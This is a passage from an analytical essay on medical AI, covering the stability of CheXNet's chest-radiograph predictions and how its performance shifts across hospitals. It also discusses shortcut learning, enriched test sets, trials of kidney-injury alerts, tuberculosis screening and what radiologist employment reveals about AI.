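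Predictions for individual patients varied widely from one version to another. In the paper's main example, one version put a patient's risk of pneumonia at the 48th percentile of all predictions and another put it at the 95th. That patient was typical, since the gap between the highest and lowest ranking for pneumonia averaged 45 percentile points. The AUC stays steady because it averages over many pairs of patients, so patients who move up in one version offset others who move down.

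This weakens the case for CheXNet as a consistent second opinion. Once trained, a model always produces the same prediction for the same image, but that prediction may depend on an arbitrary choice made during training. Zech, Forde and Littman suggest averaging the predictions of ten models as a simple remedy. This reduced the variation, relative to the size of the predictions, by nearly 70%. They also point out that radiologists are inconsistent. In a study they cite from Massachusetts General Hospital, radiologists who read the same abdominal CT scans twice disagreed with themselves 25% of the time.

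### Newer models at new sites

Recent studies have found different drops in performance when a model is tested on images from another hospital. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of four public collections and tested them on the other three. The networks trained on ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection, had average AUCs between 0.869 and 0.921 on images from that collection. Their average AUCs were between 0.723 and 0.895 on images from a Spanish hospital, but between 0.484 and 0.538 on Stanford's CheXpert collection, which is about as good as guessing.

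Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also tested NIH-trained networks on Stanford images and found a much smaller loss. For the 121-layer design that CheXNet used, the average AUC over eight findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824. On images from two hospitals in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 over ten findings. They think the rise is due to cleaner labels, since panels of radiologists had labelled the new images. Rafferty and Rajan relied mostly on labels that software had extracted from reports, but labels alone are unlikely to explain the difference between 0.82 and their 0.5 at Stanford. Something in how they prepared the data or trained the networks probably contributed, so other models won't necessarily do as badly at a new hospital.

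Both studies found that a threshold chosen at one site worked badly at another. With the threshold chosen at NIH, the 121-layer network detected fluid in the lung on 42% of the affected NIH radiographs but on only one of 121 at Stanford, although its AUC there was 0.83. One of Rafferty and Rajan's networks had the opposite problem on images from a Boston hospital, where it flagged nearly every image, with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 0.1%. Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing new thresholds with a sample of labelled local images, but Rafferty and Rajan think hospitals can rarely do this. If they are right, a good AUC at a new site is of little use to the patients there. All of these were standard research networks, and a commercial product may do better.

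### Enriched test sets

Even a test at new hospitals can mislead if its mix of patients is unusual. Qure.ai took its test images from hospitals in Calcutta, Pune and Mysore and wanted at least 80 examples of each finding. For a rare finding, that could have meant collecting 15,000 radiographs and paying three radiologists to read them. The company instead used enrichment, adding abnormal cases until they were more common than in practice, and needed only about 2,000 radiographs. Jha considers this contrived but not unfair, and notes that the American board examination shows radiologists only abnormal cases.

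He is right as far as sensitivity, specificity and AUC are concerned, because more cases of the same kind don't change them. Positive predictive value does change. Take a reader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and 1,000 patients:

| | 30% of patients ill | 3% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 270 of 300 | 27 of 30 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 70 of 700 | 97 of 970 |
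| Positive predictive value | 270/340 = 79% | 27/124 = 22% |
| F1 score | 0.84 | 0.35 |

The reader is equally skilled in both columns, but in the second nearly four out of five alarms are false. Zech and colleagues' results have the same pattern. They set their thresholds to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. For the model trained on data from both hospitals, 49% of the alarms were correct at Mount Sinai, but only 1.5% were correct at NIH.

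Enrichment can change which reader has the higher F1 score, the measure used for CheXNet. Suppose a more cautious reader has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%. With 30% of patients ill, this reader's F1 score is 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the first reader. With 3% ill, the cautious reader scores 0.52 and the first reader 0.35. CheXNet's lead over the average radiologist therefore applies to the mix of patients in its 420 images, and a different mix could shrink or reverse that lead.

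The choice of cases can also affect the AUC. Qure.ai's model scored 0.86 in validation and 0.92 in the test. Jha attributes the difference to the test having fewer borderline abnormalities, such as calcium in the wall of the aorta, which some radiologists report and others ignore. This is plausible, though the test's better labels may also have contributed. The score rose at new hospitals, and no one found that the model had used a shortcut. Sreenivas's rule that scores should drop is a useful warning, but a rise doesn't prove that something is wrong.

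### Photographs and radiographs

In his argument about lost resolution, Jha gives too low a figure, 64 by 64 pixels, for the typical ImageNet photograph. Most are several hundred pixels across, and networks like CheXNet's take them in at 224 by 224, about twelve times as many pixels as Jha's figure. A reduced 64 by 64 version of ImageNet exists for experiments with limited computing power, and he may have had that in mind.

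The correction doesn't refute his argument, because a radiograph still loses far more detail than a photograph when both are shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Zech and colleagues share this concern and add that a network may rely more on shortcuts when its images lack fine detail. But developers can choose a higher resolution, as Chapagai and colleagues did with 320 by 320.

Jha's own story about the "PA" mark counts against his other contrast, that a radiograph has no background to ignore. The letters were background, and the model wrongly used them. As Zech and colleagues point out, a network first trained on photographs has no built-in information that pneumonia occurs in the lungs.

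### Finding and removing shortcuts

Developers would naturally reply that shortcuts are faults engineers can fix. Sreenivas said "a simple code" would deal with the "PA" mark, and Qure.ai later tested its model at three other hospitals with good results. Jha doesn't report what the model scored at the first hospital after the fix.

That shortcut was unusually easy to find because it produced a perfect score. Suppose the hospital had marked only half of its abnormal radiographs, and the model had ranked those at the top and scored the rest as before. Its AUC would then have been 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.92. That is high but believable, so the engineers might never have looked for a shortcut.

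Once developers know what the shortcut is, they have good tools for reducing its influence. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several, including on chest radiographs where the patient's sex could serve as a clue to fluid around the lung. The best approach combined repeating the under-represented combinations of sex and disease in the training data with training the network to separate information about sex from information about disease. Both steps need a label for the shortcut on every training image, so they would not have helped with a mark that nobody had noticed.

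Cleaning the data can also cause errors. Qure.ai at first left out radiographs with medical devices to avoid confusing the model. Early in training, the model missed a six-centimetre opacity. The engineers concluded that it had mistaken the opacity for a pacemaker and decided that it needed to train on images with devices.

Heatmaps are a popular way to look for unknown shortcuts, and they might well have revealed a model that was relying on the corner of the image. They are much less useful for catching individual errors. Chapagai and colleagues found that the heatmaps for wrong answers were usually centred on the chest, just like those for correct ones. Adding this information to the model's confidence improved error detection by at most 0.011 in AUC. For the network design that CheXNet used, the heatmap is only the model's score spread over the image, so it can't be an independent check.

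*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes an auditing method that looks across many images to identify which visual features a model relies on. When the researchers asked a model that handles both text and images to separate normal from abnormal chest radiographs, one of the main features was "wiring", such as pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Many hospitals don't have the expertise for such audits. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on software that looks for lung nodules on CT, reports that the performance of imaging software has dropped by as much as 24% in outside tests. It also says that community hospitals still largely lack practical tools for checking a model after they install it.

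## Whether accuracy changes care

A model that was accurate at every hospital could still leave patients no better off, because doctors have to act on its answers and some of those actions do harm. Jha's fullest argument for this concerns a model that doesn't interpret images. The AI company DeepMind published it in 2019 to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from electronic health records. In *The Rise and Rise of Quantitative Cassandras*, Jha granted that the model's predictions were well above chance, but feared that at the bedside it could "unleash havoc of a scale one struggles to comprehend".

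### Predicting kidney injury

*A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues, 2019) describes a model developed on the records of 703,782 adult patients. The model predicted 55.8% of all episodes of kidney injury in hospital, up to 48 hours ahead, and 90.2% of those that went on to need dialysis, with two false alerts for every true one. The researchers argue for early warning because an estimated 11% of deaths in hospital follow a failure to recognise and treat a deteriorating patient promptly. Doctors normally diagnose kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A prediction could reach them before that rise.

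Jha agrees that this would help some patients, such as one who is dehydrated and taking a drug that harms the kidneys. He thinks two false alerts for each true one is not bad for this kind of prediction. But he worries that once doctors can get a prediction, they will ask for it because they would regret not having looked, and will then feel obliged to do something.

Jha illustrates this with invented patients. One is recovering from surgery, and anti-inflammatory painkillers are controlling the pain. The model predicts kidney injury, which this patient would never have developed. Because the painkillers can harm the kidneys, the doctors replace them with the opioid oxycodone. The patient becomes addicted, moves on to fentanyl and dies.

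Another patient has dangerously high blood pressure and back pain, and the doctors suspect a tear in the wall of the aorta. The best CT scan needs a contrast dye, but the model has predicted kidney injury and they worry that the dye would make it worse. They order a scan without dye, which is inconclusive. An MRI finds the tear three hours later, and then the aorta ruptures. Surgeons repair it, but by then the kidneys have gone too long without enough blood, and the predicted injury occurs because the doctors acted on the prediction.

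Jha expects most patients to suffer less dramatically, from repeated blood tests, ultrasound scans and chest radiographs that look for slight signs of fluid. A long warning time makes this worse because kidneys that haven't failed yet may still fail days later.

He also objects that the model predicts creatinine, a surrogate measure that stands in for the disease but doesn't match it exactly. He imagines a prophet who is right about 80% of deaths, but only 80% of the people counted as dead really are, so her true accuracy is 64%. By the same multiplication, if four in five patients who met the creatinine definition had a real injury, only about 27% of DeepMind's alerts would correctly predict kidney injury.

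Even the correct alerts trouble Jha. The definition of acute kidney injury is loose enough that random fluctuations in creatinine can meet it, and it includes many mild injuries that get better on their own. A model that finds more of these cases produces overdiagnosis. DeepMind's results weaken this objection a little, because the model caught a much larger share of the injuries that led to dialysis than of injuries in general. But mild injuries are so much more common that they could still account for most of the correct alerts.

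### Trials of kidney-injury alerts

Jha doesn't estimate how often such chains of events would happen. Trials of simpler alerts, which go off once creatinine has already risen, allow a partial test. These alerts come later than DeepMind's prediction, but they are nearly always right by the creatinine definition.

*For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review of kidney alerts, describes the first randomized trial, which took place at Jha's own university. F. Perry Wilson and colleagues assigned 1,201 patients to an alert and 1,192 to usual care. After seven days, the two groups did not differ on a combined measure of creatinine change, dialysis and death. Doctors did not consult kidney specialists more often or prescribe fewer drugs that harm the kidneys. They seem largely to have carried on as before, whereas Jha assumes that doctors who have information will act on it.

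*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a later, larger trial at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. According to an NHS summary of the main result, which covered 6,030 patients, 21.3% of the alert group had worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days, against 20.9% of the other patients. The relative risk was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.13. That range is equivalent to between about 1.5 fewer and 2.7 more bad outcomes per 100 patients.

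At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the rest, Physician's Weekly reported. Wilson wondered whether doctors had given too much intravenous fluid or become distracted, but told Medical Xpress in *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), "We don't have one clear culprit". Chance may partly explain a difference at two hospitals out of six. Still, seven extra deaths per 100 patients is a large difference for an alert that only told doctors about a blood test.

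*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts did not lower mortality. Kidney injury worsened in fewer patients, but more had dialysis, which could mean either timely or unnecessary treatment. Doctors consulted specialists more often and prescribed fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers. That drop in prescriptions matches the first step in Jha's story of a surgical patient, but it does not show that patients were then given opioids.

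Another trial by the Yale group is closer to that story, because its alerts covered only patients taking anti-inflammatory painkillers or two other types of drug. According to *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, the researchers could not ask patients for consent because asking would have been "an AKI alert of sorts". The 2024 meta-analysis lists this trial among those that cast doubt on whether alerts save lives.

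Study design also affects how useful alerts appear. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten non-randomized studies reported better patient outcomes, while three randomized trials found less benefit and possibly some harm. A hospital that compares patients before and after installing an alert will credit the alert with anything else that improved in the meantime.

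On this evidence, Jha was right that correct information about creatinine does not reliably help patients, but the trials did not produce havoc. The trials can't show what DeepMind's model would do, because its warnings come earlier, when treatment might help more, and two thirds of them are false, which might do more harm.

Newer models can still produce many false alerts despite a high AUC. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) describes a simulation in which models made a new prediction every 12 hours. Doctors would have had to evaluate between 17.6 and 564 alerts for each true case with the model that had the highest AUC (0.961), but only 1.5 to 2.4 with another model whose AUC was 0.924. The figure for DeepMind's model was three.

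### Why radiologists were slow to adopt AI

In radiology, a false alert first wastes the radiologist's time. Isidro and Jha (2020), in an article for the Wharton School, observed that the Radiological Society of North America had put the AI vendors at its annual meeting in the basement. Start-ups had raised more than $500 million but had few customers. Medicare and private insurers did not pay for the use of AI, and there was no robust evidence that it improved quality or cut costs. Nobody knew whether the radiologist or the algorithm would be liable for a missed finding. Isidro and Jha thought the biggest barrier was that radiologists already worked at close to full speed and were afraid AI would slow them down.

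Jha compared AI-assisted radiology to a person who offers to help you drive by looking over your shoulder and pointing out everything on the road (Perrone, 2024, *Some of the AI techniques are so good*, Associated Press). "If you want to help me drive then you take over the driving", he said. Perrone adds that radiologists who fear liability will probably double-check everything the AI does, which would eliminate much of the potential time savings.

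According to Pushkin's summary of a 2026 podcast interview, Jha said that a successful model would need to be nearly perfect, and that AI still hadn't made radiologists faster or more productive. If a model clears 7,000 radiographs as normal and is wrong about 50 of them, it is right more than 99% of the time, but a radiologist responsible for those 50 has to read all 7,000 to find them.

Jha also said in the interview that diagnosing a normal scan is harder than diagnosing disease. A reader needs to find only one convincing abnormality to call a scan abnormal, but has to rule out every abnormality to call it normal. Automation would also save the most work by clearing normal scans, since most radiographs are normal.

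Curtis Langlotz, a CheXNet co-author who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, agrees about the burden. He told Imaging Technology News for *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which detections are false. A radiologist in Michigan who calls himself an AI optimist made a similar point in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026): "It doesn't make my job easier".

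WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026), by contrast, describes new "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better. These claims are self-reported, but the practices organise their work around AI from the start, whereas Jha's complaint is mostly about AI added to existing work.

Extra work can also be worth doing if it finds more disease. Langlotz gives Knowable Magazine the example of a model that detects 95% of lung nodules while radiologists detect 90%. The radiologist will still catch some nodules that the model misses, and if their errors were unrelated, the two together would miss only one nodule in 200. To achieve that, the radiologist would have to accept the model's answer whenever it was right and reject it whenever it was wrong, which Langlotz considers the difficult part. Comparisons like the one in the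 CheXNet paper can't show how well radiologists do this. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, points out that most studies still test algorithms by themselves.

Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that, in ordinary practice, an algorithm working alongside radiologists meaningfully improved detection of brain aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst. This is a point against Jha's driving comparison, since pointing things out evidently did help. His concern about overdiagnosis still applies, because many small aneurysms never burst and treating them carries risks.

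### Tuberculosis screening without a radiologist

Jha's own counterexample comes from places where there is no radiologist to distract. In his first essay on Qure.ai, co-founder Pooja Rao tells him that in most of the world "there aren't any radiologists to replace". The company concluded that radiologists would not be its customers and turned to tuberculosis, which by Jha's figures makes 10 million people ill every year and kills 1.6 million. India has about one radiologist per 100,000 people, according to ISB's *Why Belief in AI Does Not Always Improve TB Care*.

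Jha explains that screening for tuberculosis and confirming it need different tests. A screening test should miss almost nobody with the disease, so that a negative result is reassuring. A confirmatory test should give few false positives, because treatment involves taking four drugs for several months. A normal chest radiograph rules out active tuberculosis, with rare exceptions such as infection confined to the airways, but an abnormal one can have many causes. Xpert, a test that looks for the bacterium's DNA in sputum, has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It takes two hours and costs $10 to $20 a cartridge, too much for mass screening in poor countries. Madhu Pai, an epidemiologist at McGill University, therefore recommends radiographs for everyone and Xpert for those whose radiographs are abnormal.

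Suppose that 20 of 1,000 people have tuberculosis and that a model reading their radiographs has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Suppose also that Xpert performs as Jha states and costs $15 a test, and that the model's errors are unrelated to Xpert's.

| | Model alone | Xpert for everyone | Model, then Xpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis found | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
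| People treated without having it | 294 | 20 | 6 |
| Cost of Xpert tests | $0 | $15,000 | $4,680 |

A model with such poor specificity would be a nuisance to a radiologist in Philadelphia. But when Xpert is used to check the model's positive results, a false alarm usually takes one cartridge and two hours to resolve. Used alone, the same model would lead to hundreds of people taking drugs they didn't need, the kind of overtreatment that Pai says the World Health Organization fears. DeepMind's kidney model has no confirmatory test like Xpert, so doctors who receive an alert have to act on it, or watch and wait, without knowing whether it is correct.

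This also helps resolve a tension in Jha's position. In the podcast interview, he contrasted the risks of AI for novice radiologists with its benefits for experts, who are presumably better at noticing its errors. Yet he favours AI for tuberculosis in clinics that have no expert at reading radiographs. The two views are compatible if a second test checks the AI's results, as an expert would otherwise do. They are harder to reconcile with his and Isidro's 2020 suggestion that companies adapt their models for doctors outside radiology, who might have no such test for a fracture or a brain bleed.

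The World Health Organization's 2021 guidelines approved the use of AI to detect tuberculosis, as RSTMH's *Unleashing the transformative role of Artificial Intelligence in tuberculosis control* notes. About 3.7 million cases worldwide went unreported that year, roughly half a million of them in India. In *Artificial intelligence game changer in tracking cases of tuberculosis* (2024), Qure.ai says it had screened 120,031 people at 139 Indian health facilities since February 2020, and that AI screening was identifying 30% to 40% more cases that would otherwise have gone undiagnosed. The company's own figures cover only how many cases screening finds, and patients benefit only if they then complete months of treatment. In *AI That Reads X-Rays In Seconds And Brings Expert Diagnosis Anywhere*, from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, experts call for continuous evaluation of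 the tools in real-world settings.

Jha has a practical interest in this kind of use. According to UT Southwestern, he took AI-enabled X-rays to Everest Base Camp. JAMA, which published his article on AI adoption, *Algorithms at the Gate*, interviewed him about bringing imaging to remote and poor areas.

### Dividing the work between AI and radiologists

The strongest evidence that AI can help where radiologists are available comes from breast screening. European countries have two radiologists review each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI replaced the second reviewer. Perrone reported that, in early results from 80,000 women, one radiologist with AI detected 20% more cancers than two without it, and the radiologists' workload fell by 44%.

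This is much better evidence than a reader study because the radiologists used the model while working in a real screening programme. It also shows that a model can save time without being nearly perfect, which counts against Jha. But the saving came from removing one of two human readings, and countries where a single radiologist reads each mammogram have no second reading to remove. The detection figure also doesn't show how many of the extra cancers would have harmed the women. Fewer cancers appearing between screening rounds would be better evidence of benefit. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, thinks a radiologist must still make the final diagnosis in every case.

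In 2022, European regulators approved software from the company Oxipit that reports on healthy-looking chest radiographs without a radiologist. Jha asked for this kind of takeover, and he considers this part of the job the hardest. In the United States, every program that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared by May 2024 required human involvement. American radiology organisations had told the agency in 2020 that it would be premature to clear programs that work alone.

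Rajpurkar, who led the CheXNet study, has since come close to Jha's view of AI assistance. He and Topol, Jha's former co-author, have proposed giving AI and radiologists separate roles. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. Topol adds that several recent studies did not find the synergy between doctors and generative AI that many had expected. Neither of them thinks complete automation is the solution.

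Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes three models for dividing work between AI and radiologists. AI can go first, for example by gathering the patient's history before a radiologist interprets the scan. A radiologist can go first and leave tasks such as drafting the report to AI. Or the department can sort its cases so that AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others, and both handle the rest. Only the last arrangement lets the radiologist "sit back and relax", as Jha put it, and then only for the cases that AI handles alone. This arrangement also depends on sorting the cases correctly, because a difficult scan assigned to AI alone may never reach a radiologist.

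### What employment can and can't show

Estimates of how many American radiologists use AI vary widely. Perrone cited an estimate of 2% of practices in 2024. Issue Number One put the share of radiologists who used it routinely in 2025 at around 30%, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion piece from a vendor, puts it at roughly half. The first figure is a share of practices and the others are shares of radiologists, so comparing them doesn't give a precise measure of growth, but AI use is clearly no longer marginal.

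Employment has not fallen as a result. Reed Smith's *Why is AI not replacing the demand for radiologists' services* says the number of radiologists and their salaries have kept rising, and Pushkin's summary of Jha's interview mentions a shortage.

Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains that radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis and the rest on work such as talking to patients and colleagues. Suppose diagnosis takes 40% of their time and software halves it. Each scan then needs 20% less of a radiologist's time, and a 25% increase in the number of scans cancels the saving. Demand for scans is rising, partly because busy emergency doctors find it easier to order one than to do a full physical examination, as a health-policy researcher told Issue Number One. Rules on liability and payment can also keep radiologists employed whether or not a model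 reads better than they do, so their continued employment doesn't show how accurate the models are.

A fall in employment would be just as hard to interpret, since a hospital might replace radiologists with a mediocre model to save money. AuntMinnie's contributor doubts that this would save much, because radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of hospital operating costs. In *Premature Autopsy*, Wachter recounts that Hinton advised medicine to stop training radiologists and predicted that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The shortage of radiologists shows that the advice was bad, but only tests of the models can show whether the prediction was wrong.
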